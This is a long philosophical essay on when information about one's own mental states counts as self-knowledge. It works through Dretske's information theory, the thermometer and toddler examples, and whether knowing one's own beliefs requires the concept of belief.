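# When information about one's own mental states amounts to self-knowledge

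## What is the question, and what would count as self-knowledge?

In philosophy, self-knowledge usually means knowledge of one's own mental states, such as knowing that one is in pain or that one believes it will rain. Most philosophers since Descartes have thought that it differs markedly from knowledge of the outside world, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Knowledge* (2003) notes, but they agree on little about how. Part of the dispute is about what self-knowledge requires. It requires more than carrying information about one's own states, in the loose sense that someone who examined the information could find out what those states are. A car carries such information on its dashboard but knows nothing. The main question is whether self-knowledge also requires concepts of mental states, for instance whether one must understand what a belief is in order to know that one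 has one.

A kitchen thermometer reads 70. Its pointer shows what temperature it is registering, rightly or wrongly, so the thermometer carries information about its own state as well as about the kitchen. Suzy, who is three, thinks the dog is loose. If asked whether it is, she says yes, and her answer reveals what she believes, although she has no developed concept of belief. Her mother, who has seen the open gate, believes the same thing and also knows that she believes it. She can tell a neighbour that she thinks the dog has got out but that she may be wrong.

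The thermometer and Suzy come from Fred Dretske's *Knowing What You Think vs Knowing That You Think It*. He denies that instruments have knowledge, and hardly anyone would disagree with him about that or about the mother. Suzy is the hard case. Dretske calls her an authority on what she thinks, but he concedes to his critics that this may not amount to knowing it in the sense that matters. His assumption about her age is common in psychology. The Brains Blog's *Knowledge and true belief* describes a standard test in which somebody moves a ball behind Smith's back. Four- and five-year-olds say that Smith now has a false belief about where the ball is, while a typical three-year-old fails the test.

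Unlike the thermometer, the mother is conscious, has beliefs, can say "I", and understands what a belief is. Suzy shares nearly all of this with her but, if the psychologists are right, lacks the concept of belief and whatever depends on it. Deciding whether Suzy has self-knowledge therefore comes close to deciding whether self-knowledge requires concepts.

### Terms

Mental states include beliefs, desires, moods, pains and visual experiences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Introspection* (2010) divides the states people are most often said to introspect into attitudes, such as beliefs and intentions, and conscious experiences, such as sensations. It warns that people may not introspect both by the same process. Knowing that one believes something could likewise have different requirements from knowing that one is in pain.

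A representation is a state with the function of indicating how things are. McIntyre, in *Naturalizing Phenomenology*, quotes Dretske's formula that a system represents a property if and only if it has the function of indicating that property. Because a thing can fail to perform its function, a representation can be wrong. A speedometer that points to 50 when the car is doing 60 misrepresents the speed.

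Many mental states have both a content and an attitude. If Suzy believes that the dog is loose, her brother hopes that it is, and her mother fears that it is, their mental states have the same content, that the dog is loose, but involve different attitudes. To believe a content is to take it to be true, as the mother does when she goes out with a lead to look for the dog.

A concept is a capacity to think of things as being of a certain kind, and someone who has it can use it in many different thoughts. Someone with the concept of a dog can think that the dog is loose, that dogs bark, and that the animal next door is not a dog. Someone with the concept of a representation, or of a kind of representation such as belief, can also metarepresent, which means representing a representation as a representation. The mother does this when she thinks that she believes the dog is loose. A photograph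 of a thermometer is not a metarepresentation, because it shows the dial only as a shape and not as something that could indicate the temperature correctly or incorrectly.

Introspection is any way of learning about one's own current mental states that nobody else can use to learn about them. Noticing that a headache has grown duller is an example, but learning that one is angry by seeing one's face in a mirror is not, because anyone else could learn it from the same face. Philosophers often add further conditions, and the entry on introspection lists the usual ones: the process must be fairly direct, it must detect a state that already existed, and it must take some effort. The effort condition would exclude the brain's constant automatic monitoring of its own activity. None of the three conditions is universally accepted.

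### Awareness of things and awareness of facts

The word "aware" covers two different relations, and confusing them makes self-knowledge look easier than it is. In an example from Dretske's *The Epistemology of Pain*, a person can see an armadillo, and so be aware of it, without being aware that it is an armadillo or even knowing what an armadillo is. Object-awareness is awareness of a thing. Dretske counts events, conditions and states as things, so a pain can be one. Fact-awareness is awareness that something is true of a thing, and Dretske thinks it requires belief or knowledge, which in turn require concepts.

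Dretske then applies the distinction to the mind. He assumes that nobody can be in pain without feeling it, and that feeling a pain is a way of being aware of it. It doesn't follow that whoever is in pain knows it, because feeling a pain is object-awareness, while knowing that one is in pain is fact-awareness. Chickens presumably feel pain, and they squawk and squirm because it hurts, but we can explain the squawking without supposing that a chicken understands what pain is or believes that it is in pain. Similarly, human infants cry because they are hungry, not because they think they are.

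A person can also fail to know a fact despite having every concept needed to think it. In another of Dretske's examples, a woman sees six rocks on a shelf and looks away while someone adds a seventh. When she looks back, she sees all seven clearly but does not notice any difference. She is aware of the additional rock but does not know that there is one.

The distinction between awareness of objects and awareness of facts may not line up neatly with the possession of concepts. Dretske pairs the first with sensory representation and the second with conceptual representation. Byrne and Paul (2015), in the university course notes *Dretske on introspection*, ask whether these pairs match. When a straight stick looks bent, the experience presents the stick as bent, which is already something like a fact, and it does so at the sensory level. If they are right, there is room for nonconceptual content,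 which a state can have even if its owner lacks the concepts we use to describe it. An animal might then have a state that represents its own condition as being a certain way without having any concept of that condition, and the chicken's case would be less clear than Dretske makes it.

### What might have to be added

Information about a state could fall short of knowledge of it for several reasons, and each suggests a different requirement.

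One possible reason to deny the thermometer self-knowledge concerns function. The pointer on the kitchen wall has the function of indicating the temperature. One can also read off the pointer what the thermometer represents, but nobody gave it the function of indicating that. Someone who thinks this disqualifies the thermometer would require a component whose function, by design, evolution or learning, is to indicate the system's own states. A related objection is that the thermometer doesn't use the information about its own state. A heating controller that ignores its sensor when the readings become erratic does use such information. But it has no concept of a reading and doesn't classify the erratic ones as misrepresentations. The requirement at issue in Suzy's case is that a system have such concepts and apply them to its own states.

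Even applying a concept to one's own mental state may not be enough for self-knowledge if the thought is not a first-person one. Suppose a woman finds an unsigned diary page, written that morning, and concludes that the writer is in love, without realizing that she wrote it herself. She has applied the concept of love to the right person without thinking "I am in love". The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy draws a related but finer distinction between being conscious of oneself thinking something and being conscious only of the thought, which need not involve any awareness of a self.

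The last two requirements for self-knowledge are belief and warrant. Dretske denies that instruments have knowledge on the grounds that the relevant kind of knowledge implies belief, and instruments have no beliefs. Warrant is whatever separates knowing from being right by luck. A man who comes to believe from a horoscope that he is envious, and happens to be right, does not know that he is envious. Someone can also have warrant without belief. Dretske suggests in a note that animals and small children have the warrant for believing that they are aware of things, and lack only the belief.

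These requirements are connected. To believe that one believes something, it seems, one has to think of oneself as believing, which requires the concept of belief. So anyone who holds that self-knowledge always consists in a belief about one's mental state has a simple argument for the conceptual requirement, the thesis that knowing one's own mental state requires a concept of that kind of state. Anyone who rejects the conceptual requirement has to deny either that all knowledge takes the form of belief or that every belief of this sort needs the concept. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, William James and Bertrand Russell held opposing views on this requirement. James thought that self-knowledge requires classifying the state, for example as pain or as coldness, while Russell thought that direct acquaintance with a thing is already a form of knowledge, without concepts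 or beliefs.

The conceptual requirement says that concepts are necessary for self-knowledge, not that they are sufficient, and an argument about one thesis often has no bearing on the other. Nobody supposes that a concept is sufficient by itself, since a person can understand what jealousy is without knowing whether he is jealous. The serious version of the sufficiency thesis is that a person who has the concept of a state, and is in that state, knows that she is in it. Dretske considers a version of this for awareness, on which anyone who understands what awareness is, and is aware of something, knows that she is aware of it. The philosopher Sydney Shoemaker defended a similar claim about beliefs and desires. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Introspection* quotes him limiting the claim to subjects who can conceive of themselves as having these states, and allowing that they might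 have to reflect on the matter first.

A lover who understands jealousy but fails to notice his own is a problem for sufficiency, at least if the thesis is extended to emotions. So is David Armstrong's example of a truck driver who "comes to" after hours on the road and realises that he has been driving without any awareness of what he was doing. Both men have the relevant concepts, so neither case gives any reason to think that a creature without them could have self-knowledge. Conversely, if chickens turned out to know that they are in pain, the conceptual requirement would be false, but this would not affect Shoemaker's claim about sufficiency.

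### Privileged access and the main answers

Suzy's mother seems better placed than her neighbours to know what she herself believes, because she apparently doesn't have to find out, as they do, by listening to what she says or watching what she does. Philosophers call this advantage privileged access. According to Bilgrami (2010), the intuition behind the phrase is that self-knowledge is more direct and less prone to error than other knowledge, though both notions need refining. An older edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Knowledge* reports that William Alston listed well over a dozen senses of "privileged access" in 1971.

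Most uses of the term "self-knowledge" involve two ideas. Self-knowledge is especially secure, and people get it, at least sometimes, by a method that only the person concerned can use. Claims about its security vary in strength. Infallibility means that nobody can be wrong when she believes, on the basis of introspection, that she is in a certain mental state. Self-intimation means that nobody can be in the state without knowing it. Few philosophers now accept either claim for mental states in general. Weaker claims are that introspective beliefs are always justified, even when they are false, and that they do not rest on inference or evidence.

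Information alone does not explain this privilege. Anyone in the kitchen can read the thermometer on the wall, so the information it carries is not specially available to the thermometer itself. An account of self-knowledge therefore has to explain the privilege or show why people only seem to have it. Some philosophers and psychologists take the second view. Winokur (2022) names Alison Gopnik, Peter Carruthers and Quassim Cassam among those who deny that people's knowledge of their own attitudes, such as beliefs, is specially secure or gained by a special method.

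The main accounts do not all aim at the same states, so some of them could be true together.

- Dretske, in his earlier work, held that we learn about our experiences by perceiving other things, much as one learns one's weight from the pointer on a bathroom scale.
- Alex Byrne thinks that a person can find out whether she believes it is raining by considering the weather and inferring the belief from the rain.
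- For Armstrong and other defenders of inner sense, a mechanism in the brain scans mental states and produces representations of them.
- Carruthers holds that we interpret ourselves, and know our beliefs and desires by much the same means as we know other people's.
- Christopher Peacocke argues that a conscious judgment can itself give one a reason to ascribe the corresponding belief to oneself, without any inference.
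- On Shoemaker's view, part of what it is for a rational creature with the right concepts to believe something is to believe that it believes it.
- Richard Moran and others trace our knowledge of our beliefs and intentions to the fact that we form them for reasons and answer for them.
- Expressivists compare "I'm in pain" to a wince, which comes straight from the pain and not from a judgment about it.
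- Followers of Russell hold that we are directly acquainted with our experiences, and some of them count this as knowledge even where there is no concept and no belief.
- In his later work Dretske proposed that we learn by introspection what we think, but may have to learn in some other way that we think it.

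## When does a state carry information about the system it belongs to?

Philosophers who write about information in perception and thought usually start from a definition Dretske gave in 1981, if only to argue against it. *Précis of Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (Dretske, 1983) restates and defends that definition. Dretske wanted to explain minds in terms of information, so he could not treat information as something that minds read into events. On his view, information existed before minds did, and gauges, tracks in the snow and neurons carry it whether or not anyone notices.

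### The definition

A signal r carries the information that s is F when

P(s is F | r and k) = 1, but P(s is F | k alone) < 1.

Here s is the thing the information is about, F is some property of it, and k is whatever the receiver already knows about the possibilities. A fuel gauge carries the information that there is petrol in the tank only if the probability that there is some, given the gauge's reading, is 1. The second half of the definition rules out what was certain anyway, so no gauge reading carries the information that seven is prime.

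It follows that information, unlike representation, is always true. If the tank is empty, nothing carries the information that it is half full. Dretske says that false information is no more a kind of information than a decoy duck is a kind of duck.

The clause about k is there because people who know different things learn different things from the same signal. In his example, a chess player finds out that her opponent's knight is not on a certain square. If she already knows that the opponent's other pieces occupy all but one of the other squares it could have reached, she has the information that it is on the remaining one. A spectator who doesn't know this learns only that the knight is not on the first square.

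The clause about background knowledge looks circular, because Dretske also wants to define knowledge in terms of information. According to Andrea Scarantino's *Information as a Probabilistic Difference Maker*, Dretske answered that one can apply the definition again to the background knowledge, and so on, until one reaches information that depends on no earlier knowledge. Scarantino adds that, as far as he knows, nobody has worked this out in detail.

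The probabilities in the definition have to reflect a lawful dependence, not a coincidence. Suppose two neighbouring rooms are both at 72 degrees. A thermometer in one of them carries information about that room, because it would not read 72 unless the room were at 72. It carries no information about the other room, which could have been freezing without changing the reading. Scarantino reports that by 1988 Dretske had relaxed this condition, requiring only that something, whether a law or not, explain why the correlation persists.

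### Why the probability has to be 1

Requiring a probability of 1 is demanding, and Dretske gives three reasons for it. First, he argues that a signal that carries two pieces of information must also carry their conjunction, which a lower threshold would not guarantee. Suppose that 0.9 were enough, and that a symptom made it 0.91 probable that a patient had a certain infection and 0.91 probable that she had a certain allergy. The symptom would carry both pieces of information. But if the two conditions are independent, the probability that she has both is only about 0.83, so the symptom would not carry the information that she has both.

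Another reason is what he calls the xerox principle: if C carries the information that B, and B carries the information that A, then C carries the information that A. A perfect copy of a perfect copy loses nothing. If the sound reaching someone's ear carries the information that the doorbell is ringing, and the ringing carries the information that somebody is pressing the button, then the sound carries that information too. The principle fails for any threshold below 1, because each link in a chain can reach the threshold while the whole chain falls short.

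Dretske's remaining reason for requiring a probability of 1 is that information is tied to knowledge. If someone draws a ball without looking from a bag of 94 red balls and 6 white ones, she can't know that it is red just from knowing what was in the bag. Better odds don't help, since someone who holds one of a million tickets in a fair lottery can't know before the draw that hers will lose. In *Epistemology and Information*, Dretske says that information is necessary for knowledge. If having information is also supposed to put someone in a position to know, any probability below 1 is too low. This reason has no force for those who want a concept of information for some other purpose, as most of Dretske's critics do.

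### A monitor that is right 95% of the time

Suppose a system contains an internal monitor that reports whether the system is in state B. The system is in B half the time, and the monitor's report is correct 95% of the time both when the system is in B and when it is not.

Claude Shannon's mathematical theory of communication measures how much the reports reduce uncertainty about B. Before any report, B is as likely as heads on a fair coin, and the uncertainty is 1 bit. After a report that B is present, its probability is 0.95, and the uncertainty that remains is

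−(0.95 × log₂ 0.95 + 0.05 × log₂ 0.05) ≈ 0.286 bits.

A report that B is absent leaves the same amount of uncertainty, so the monitor transmits an average of 1 − 0.286, or about 0.71 bits, out of a possible 1.

Dretske's definition, however, requires a probability of 1, so a report from this monitor, at 0.95, does not carry the information that B is present. On a suggestion of his that Scarantino quotes, it carries at most the information that B is probably present. A second monitor that reads the first with the same reliability will be right about B in 0.95² + 0.05², or 90.5%, of cases, and a third that reads the second will be right in about 86%. If the threshold for carrying information were 0.95 instead, the second monitor would carry information about the first, and the first about B, but the second would carry none about B.

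A more cautious monitor gives the opposite result. Suppose it never reports B when B is absent, but misses B nine times out of ten when B is present. It transmits only about 0.05 bits on average, yet each of its rare positive reports carries the information that B is present. Shannon's measure is an average over everything a channel might transmit, and Dretske points out that the contents of messages can't be averaged. We can average the amounts of information in the news that his grandmother has had a stroke and the news that his daughter is getting married, but we can't learn from that average what either message was about.

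### Is the standard too strict?

In *Probability and information*, a commentary on Dretske's summary of his own book, Patrick Suppes objects that a requirement of probability 1 fits almost nothing outside an idealized world. A Geiger counter in a real experiment misses some particles and gives some false alarms, but it would be absurd to say that the experiment conveys no information. When a lawyer is on holiday, his office can have information about where he is without knowing exactly where. Suppes is also not persuaded by the first two arguments for probability 1. He sees nothing wrong with the result about conjunctions, because people are rightly less sure of a conclusion the more separate pieces of evidence it depends on. Information decays as people copy it, but they expect this and allow for it. In the monitor example, the second monitor still transmits about 0.55 bits about B, which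 seems a better description than saying that it transmits nothing.

Scarantino therefore drops the requirement. On his account, a signal carries information about a state of affairs whenever it changes the probability of that state, relative to some background data. He measures the change by the logarithm of the ratio of the new probability to the old. A positive report from the first monitor provides log₂(0.95/0.5), or about 0.93 bits, in favour of B. It provides the same amount even when the monitor is mistaken and B is absent.

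*Prospects for probabilistic theories of natural information*, by Ulrich Stegmann, compares three weaker accounts. Nicholas Shea holds that a signal carries the information that a condition obtains if the condition is more likely with the signal than without it, for some natural reason that holds within a certain region. An earlier account by Scarantino and Gualtiero Piccinini is similar but allows accidental correlations. Ruth Millikan required a non-accidental correlation strong enough to have influenced how organisms use the sign, through natural selection or learning. Stegmann notes that this makes information depend on its users, and that Millikan has since distanced herself from the idea.

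He also distinguishes how often two things occur together from whether one makes the other more likely, since people call both correlation. Suppose that B is present 95% of the time and an internal monitor always reports it. The monitor is right as often as the one in the worked example, but its reports don't change the probability of B. So even on the weaker accounts, a high rate of accurate reports about one's own states is not enough to show that the reports carry information about those states.

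Dretske anticipated the complaint about strictness. A voltmeter's spring could weaken, its leads could change resistance, or a prankster could tamper with it. If every such possibility counted, all channels would carry only noise, and the theory of communication would have no application. We can speak of information only if we treat some conditions as fixed, which he calls channel conditions. Similarly, we call a refrigerator empty although it is full of air. He admits that the choice of which conditions to treat as fixed is somewhat arbitrary, but he doesn't count this against his account because he thinks our ordinary concept of knowledge is arbitrary in the same way.

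This seems a good answer for the voltmeter, whose spring could fail but doesn't. It helps less with the monitor, which does go wrong one time in twenty. If all the errors occurred when the system overheated, we could treat a normal temperature as a channel condition and say that, as long as the system stays cool, the reports carry the information that B is present. If the errors have no such pattern, there is no such condition to hold fixed. Scarantino makes a similar point about the doorbell. We can ignore the possibility of a button-pressing demon, but children really do ring and run away, so the ring does not guarantee that a visitor is at the door.

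Dretske could accept that most such signals carry only the information that something is probably so. The weaker accounts also have a drawback, which Scarantino acknowledges. A signal can raise the probability of something false, so a belief that rests on information in his sense need not be knowledge, and he gives up trying to define knowledge in terms of information. The disagreement is partly about how the word "information" should be used. It makes little difference to whether a system can have information about itself, because on either account a system can very easily have it.

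### Why information about oneself is cheap

Taken literally, the definition implies that any state that might not have occurred carries the information that it has occurred, because the definition allows a signal to be its own source. For example, the probability that a pointer stands at 70, given that it stands at 70, is 1, and without that assumption the probability is less than 1.

A state carries information about a representation if it depends lawfully on that representation and would not occur without it. Suppose Suzy's belief that the dog is loose makes her heart beat in a pattern that nothing else produces. The pattern then carries the information that she believes the dog is loose. If the pattern warms her fingertips to a temperature that nothing else produces, then by the xerox principle that temperature carries the same information. Neither the pattern nor the temperature carries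 the information that the dog is loose, because Suzy might be mistaken.

In reality, running and fright also speed up the heart, so Dretske's definition would exclude most examples of this kind. The weaker accounts would include them, because a fast pulse can make it somewhat more likely that a person has a particular belief, even if the pulse has many other causes.

A state that carries information about the world also tends to carry information about the system it belongs to. If a brain state carries the information that the doorbell is ringing, and can do so only through a certain state of the inner ear, then it also carries information about the inner ear. But someone who hears the bell does not normally learn anything about her inner ear, and she may not know that she has one.

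### The thermometer

The kitchen thermometer is a simpler case. Its pointer stands at 70 on a dial marked in degrees Fahrenheit. If the thermometer has the function of indicating temperature and its scale is in order, a pointer at 70 is enough for it to represent the kitchen as being at 70 degrees. The probability that it represents the kitchen this way, given the pointer's position, is therefore 1. Dretske concludes that the thermometer carries information about how it represents the temperature, though "in a somewhat degenerate sense". He may call it degenerate because the pointer's position and the representation are the same state.

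Now suppose that the kitchen is really at 65 degrees and the thermometer is faulty. The pointer no longer carries the information that the kitchen is at 70, because that is false. It still carries the information that the thermometer represents the kitchen as being at 70. The reading is in a sense infallible about what the thermometer represents, because the two cannot fail to match, even though the thermometer knows nothing.

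All of this assumes that the thing on the wall represents temperature, but the pointer doesn't show this. Dretske says that someone who wondered whether it was a thermometer, a badly designed wind gauge, a door stop or a work of art couldn't find out by looking at it. What an artefact is for depends on what its designers intended or how people use it, and these facts lie outside the object. Brains don't have labels saying what their states represent, as some gauges do (ALTIMETER, for example).

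His definition explains why the pointer's position can carry information about how the thermometer represents the temperature, but not the information that it represents anything. If we treat the thermometer's function as fixed, the position carries the first piece of information. But then the probability that the thermometer represents temperature was 1 before anyone looked at the pointer, and no signal can carry the information that something is so if that was already certain. If we instead treat the function as an open question, a pointer at 70 might belong to a door stop, so its position carries neither the information that the device represents the kitchen as being at 70 degrees nor the information that it represents anything.

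Other features of the device might carry the information that it is a thermometer. In a shop that sells no dummies, the look of a dial can make it certain that something is a thermometer, and Dretske's treatment of channel conditions seems to allow us to ignore dummies that nobody has made. He says only that an object "typically" doesn't reveal its function. The safer claim is that no intrinsic feature makes something a representation, although in the right surroundings such a feature might be a reliable sign that it is one. This would matter because he uses the thermometer as a model of what people can learn by introspection.

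### What an indicator function adds

Alcohol expands as it gets warmer, whether it is in a household thermometer or a medicine bottle. In either container, it carries information about the temperature, but only the alcohol in the thermometer represents the temperature and so can misrepresent it. Dretske attributes this difference to function. We use the alcohol in the thermometer to find out the temperature, which gives it the function of indicating the temperature, whereas the alcohol in the bottle has no such function.

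An indicator function makes error possible because the function belongs to a type of thing, and a particular instance of that type can fail to perform it. A blue patch on a map means water because mapmakers use blue ink to carry the information that there is water in a certain place. If a careless mapmaker puts a blue patch in the middle of a desert, the patch carries no information about water, since there is none there. But it still represents water there, because it is an instance of a type with that function.

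Dretske thinks that learning can give brain states functions, although nobody assigns them in this way. A child learning what birds are sees birds and other things, and adults correct her mistakes. If the teaching works, some structure in her brain comes to respond to the information that a thing is a bird. When she later sees an aeroplane and says "bird", an instance of that structure occurs without the information the structure developed to carry, and she has a false belief.

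As Stephen Stich describes it, Dretske's later account relies on conditioning. An inner state C indicates a condition F but at first has no effect on a movement M. Training then makes C cause M because C indicates F. From then on, C has the function of indicating F, and since it also helps control behaviour, it is a belief or something close to one.

Dretske's other natural source of functions is evolution, where selection over many generations replaces training. Stegmann describes an example of Millikan's that shows it can be hard to say what the function is. Some marine bacteria navigate by magnetic north, which correlates with oxygen-poor water in the northern hemisphere. If a ship carried one of them south of the equator, its magnetic sense would lead it astray. That sense would misrepresent where the water is if its function is to indicate oxygen-poor water, but not if its function is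 only to indicate north.

The information a state carries does not by itself determine what the state represents, because whatever carries the information that something is water also carries the information that it contains oxygen. Dretske asks why a child who learns the word "water" does not learn to represent oxygen instead. He answers that we can test her with rust and air, which contain oxygen but are not water. If she doesn't respond to them as she responds to water, her training did not make her sensitive to oxygen.

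Some philosophers doubt that functions can do what Dretske needs. Godfrey-Smith (1992), in *Indication and adaptation*, argues that combining correlation with function does not produce representation, though he thinks the way it fails points towards a better theory. *Naturalizing Semantics* argues more specifically that the appeal to learning does not show that misrepresentation is possible. One possible reason for doubt is that if the child called aeroplanes birds throughout her training and nobody corrected her, it is unclear why her brain state should have the function of indicating birds rather than that of indicating birds or aeroplanes. If functions cannot explain error, Dretske's theory explains information but does not yet explain belief, including beliefs about beliefs.

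### What is still missing

Suppose functions do explain error, and a manufacturer adds a second dial to the kitchen thermometer whose function is to indicate where the first dial's pointer stands. The second dial can be wrong, for example if a wire comes loose and it sticks at 65. The pointer's shadow on the wall also carries information about the pointer's position, but it can't be wrong in this way because it doesn't have the function of indicating that position. The thermometer now has a part that represents one of its own states, but it still doesn't know anything.

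On Dretske's account, as Jaeger (2004) formulates it, carrying information is not enough for knowledge. Someone knows that a thing is F if and only if she believes it is and the information that it is F causes or sustains her belief. Dretske illustrates what it means for information to cause a belief with a friend who has agreed to give three quick knocks, pause, and give three more. If the pattern convinces the listener that her friend has arrived, she knows it. If any knock would have convinced her and somebody else might have been at the door, she doesn't know it, even though she is right and the knocks carried that information.

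Information about oneself can help to cause a true belief without giving knowledge. A man's anger may make his heart pound in a pattern that nothing else produces, and he may notice the pounding and conclude that he is angry. If he would have concluded this from any pounding, he does not know from the pounding that he is angry, because the pattern that carries the information is not what convinced him.

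Dretske's account of knowledge does not require reasons or justification. He wanted it to allow that a frog, a rat or his dog could know things. So if such animals don't know their own mental states, on his account it must be because they have no beliefs about those states, or because the right information does not cause those beliefs, and not because they can't justify them.

The second dial also represents a representation without representing it as one. Dretske's test for the child who learns about water applies here. If someone connects the dial to a needle on a door stop, the dial will respond exactly as before, because its function is to indicate the position of a needle, whether or not the needle represents anything. To do better, a device would have to treat a pointer at 70, a column of alcohol at 70 and a printed "70" as representing the same temperature, ignore the needle on the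 door stop, and distinguish a wrong reading from one that is merely different. A device that could do all this would have at least the beginnings of a concept of representation.

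## Why might information without concepts fall short of knowledge?

A thermometer with a second dial still knows nothing, and on Dretske's view the main reason is that it has no beliefs. His accounts of knowledge and belief together give an argument that nobody can know she is in a mental state unless she has the concept of that kind of state:

1. Someone knows that a thing is F only if she believes that it is F and the information that it is F causes or sustains her belief.
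2. Nobody can believe that a thing is F without having the concept of F.
3. So nobody can know that she believes something without the concept of belief, or know that she is experiencing something without the concept of experience.

If the premises are true, more information cannot make up for a missing concept. A creature without the concept of belief could have complete and accurate information about its beliefs and still not know that it had any.

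The definition of knowledge in the first premise is undemanding in some ways. Dretske doesn't require the believer to be reliable in general. A gullible man who would believe anyone who told him there were three elephants in the garden still knows they are there when he sees them. Similarly, a man who believes whatever his therapist tells him about his feelings could know that his foot hurts, if the pain itself produces the belief. Jäger (2004) points out in *Skepticism, Information, and Closure* that a person also doesn't have to know that she knows. If she did, a child without the concept of knowledge would know nothing, not even that her father is home when she is looking at him.

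Dretske intended the definition only for knowledge by perception, such as seeing that something is blue or that someone is one's grandmother. People do not see their own beliefs, so applying the definition to self-knowledge extends it. But the argument depends only on the part of the definition that makes belief necessary for knowledge.

### Analog and digital coding

The premise that belief requires concepts comes from Dretske's distinction between seeing and believing. He conjectures that a two-year-old's experience of the world is as rich as an adult's, but that she lacks the ability to form reliable beliefs about what she sees. When he and his daughter look at a daisy, he sees it as a daisy and she sees it simply as a flower.

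Dretske explains this as a difference between analog and digital coding, using both terms in a special sense. As Aydede and Güzeldere (2005) restate the distinction in *Cognitive Architecture, Concepts, and Introspection*, a signal carries in digital form the most specific information it carries about a thing, and in analog form any less specific information that follows from this by logic or natural law.

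A colour photograph of a cube carries information about the cube's exact shade, size and orientation, and about the light falling on it. It also carries the information that the object is a cube, but in analog form, because it carries it only as part of this more specific information. The judgement "it is a cube" carries the same information in digital form, because it contains nothing more specific. The judgement also carries, in analog form, the information that the object has six faces.

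Suppose the object could have had any of 8 shapes, 16 colours and 32 positions, all equally likely and independent. A photograph that shows all three carries 3 + 4 + 5 = 12 bits of information, and the judgement keeps only the 3 bits about shape. Dretske thinks losing the other 9 is essential, because a system that has discarded nothing has not classified anything. A program that recognises the letter A must respond to every A in the same way, ignoring its size, colour and tilt.

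A child forms the concept of a bird in a similar way. Her training produces a structure that responds to the information that something is a bird and not to anything else in her experience. Dretske identifies the concept with this type of structure, and the belief that something is a bird involves an instance of it. Before we acquire such structures, he writes, "we can see but we do not believe."

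Chater (1989), in *Information and Information Processing*, objects that the line between perception and cognition depends on which possibilities the theorist chooses to count. For example, if everything in the studio had to be the same colour and in the same position, the photograph would carry only the 3 bits about shape. It would look no different, but it would now carry in digital form the information that the object is a cube, as the judgement does.

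Discarding information is also too common to be what makes something a concept. A thermostat that switches the heating on below 20 degrees ignores the exact temperature, but it has no concept of cold. Aydede and Güzeldere add that conceptual representations control voluntary behaviour and that people can use them when the things represented are absent, as when remembering or imagining a cube. These conditions exclude the thermostat, and they seem to explain what a concept is better than digital coding does.

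### Acquiring a concept of one's own states

When a chair looks blue to Suzy, her experience may carry the information that the chair is blue. It also carries information about itself, in the weak sense that any state carries the information that it has occurred. On Dretske's account, neither gives her a belief until some structure in her responds selectively to it.

Learning the word "blue" is unlikely to give Suzy a structure that responds to her own experience. The things adults point to when they teach her the word usually both are blue and look blue to her, so her successes don't show which of the two facts she is responding to. As with water and oxygen, she has to be tested on something that separates the two, such as a white chair under a blue lamp. A child with both concepts can say that the chair looks blue but is white. If Suzy gives the same answer when asked what colour it is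 and what colour it looks, there is no evidence yet that she has a concept of looking blue as well as one of being blue.

The concept of belief is harder to acquire. A structure for it would have to respond to what Suzy's beliefs that the dog is loose and that Daddy is home have in common, despite their different contents. It would also have to ignore her hope that the dog is loose, even though that hope has the same content as the first belief. Learning about dogs gives her no practice in this, because she learns to pick out information about dogs and disregard the rest, including information about herself.

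Aydede and Güzeldere propose an easier way to acquire concepts of colour experience. They think the structure underlying the concept of red carries information about the experience as well as about red things, so people can use the same structure to think about either. If they are right, Suzy would not need a new structure to think about her experience of red, but she would still have to learn to use her existing one in a new way.

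### Suzy and the scope objection

Suzy is an authority on whether she thinks the dog is loose, even if an adult knows better whether the dog is actually loose. In his essay on knowing what one thinks, Dretske at first says that she knows what she thinks without knowing that she thinks it. She couldn't describe herself this way, because that would require thinking of what she believes as something she believes.

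He then considers an objection. Suppose the answer to a difficult mathematical problem is 24, and Suzy sees 24 written on the board. She knows which number is on the board, but she doesn't know the answer because she doesn't know that this number is the answer. Similarly, she may know that she told Mommy the dog is loose. That is also what she thinks, but she doesn't know that it is what she thinks.

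The objection turns on what philosophers call the scope of "knows". The sentence "Suzy knows what she thinks" could mean either of two things:

- Of what she thinks, Suzy knows that it is that the dog is loose.
- Suzy knows that what she thinks is that the dog is loose.

In the sentence beginning "Of what she thinks", the speaker uses the concept of thinking to identify what Suzy's knowledge is about, so Suzy need not have that concept. In the other sentence, thinking is part of what she knows, so she must have it. Dretske calls the objection fair and concedes that Suzy's case does not show that she knows what she thinks in any relevant sense. He turns instead to an adult who has all the concepts. He still holds that Suzy knows, *of* what she thinks, that it is that the dog is loose, just as someone can know what Dretske's brother is doing without knowing that he is Dretske's brother.

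This may still credit her with too much. Someone who watches Dretske's brother mowing a lawn can think of him as "that man". Suzy also needs some way of thinking about the content of her belief to know anything about it. "What I told Mommy" would work, but it requires a concept of telling and applies only to things she has said. If she can think only about the dog, and not about the content of her belief, it is hard to see what she knows apart from facts about the dog. She may not even know that the dog is loose, because her belief could be false and the dog could be asleep in the kitchen.

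Suzy's reliability doesn't show that she has self-knowledge either. If she is sincere and understands the question, her answer matches her belief because it comes from that belief. Her mother can learn from the answer what Suzy believes, but Suzy could answer just as reliably if she had never thought about anyone's mind. In Chater's example, a footprint in a flowerbed can carry the information that a murderer escaped through the window, even if the detective ignores it and nobody ever learns this. Suzy's authority about her beliefs seems to consist in being a good source of information about them, and she can be one without knowing that she has those beliefs.

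### Does knowledge require belief?

Dretske gives an example of information that is not knowledge because the person lacks the corresponding belief. Someone glances around a well-lit room and sees all 28 people in it, but doesn't count them. Her experience contains the information that there are 28, but she doesn't believe that there are, and nobody would say she knows it. She could find out by counting, but being able to find something out is different from knowing it.

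Philosophers who deny that knowledge requires belief often cite a nervous pupil who learned the dates of battles years ago and gets them right, but thinks he is guessing. Perhaps he knows the dates without believing his answers. But this would not help anyone who wants to credit Suzy with self-knowledge, because the pupil has the concepts of a battle and a date. Someone who rejects the conceptual requirement needs an example of knowledge without the relevant concept, and followers of Russell think acquaintance with a pain is one.

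Dretske's definition gives no independent reason to reject that example. In his summary he calls belief the attitude "most often taken as the subjective component of knowledge", but he does not argue that every kind of knowledge must include it. The case of the 28 people concerns knowledge that something is so. A defender of acquaintance can agree about that case and still hold that there is another kind of knowledge.

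### How demanding are the concepts that belief requires?

Dretske's account makes it almost true by definition that belief requires concepts, since a belief involves an instance of a type of structure, and that type is a concept. But having a concept in this sense need not involve much understanding. If a frog can know that there is a fly in front of it, as Dretske wanted to allow, its concept of a fly must be much simpler than a biologist's.

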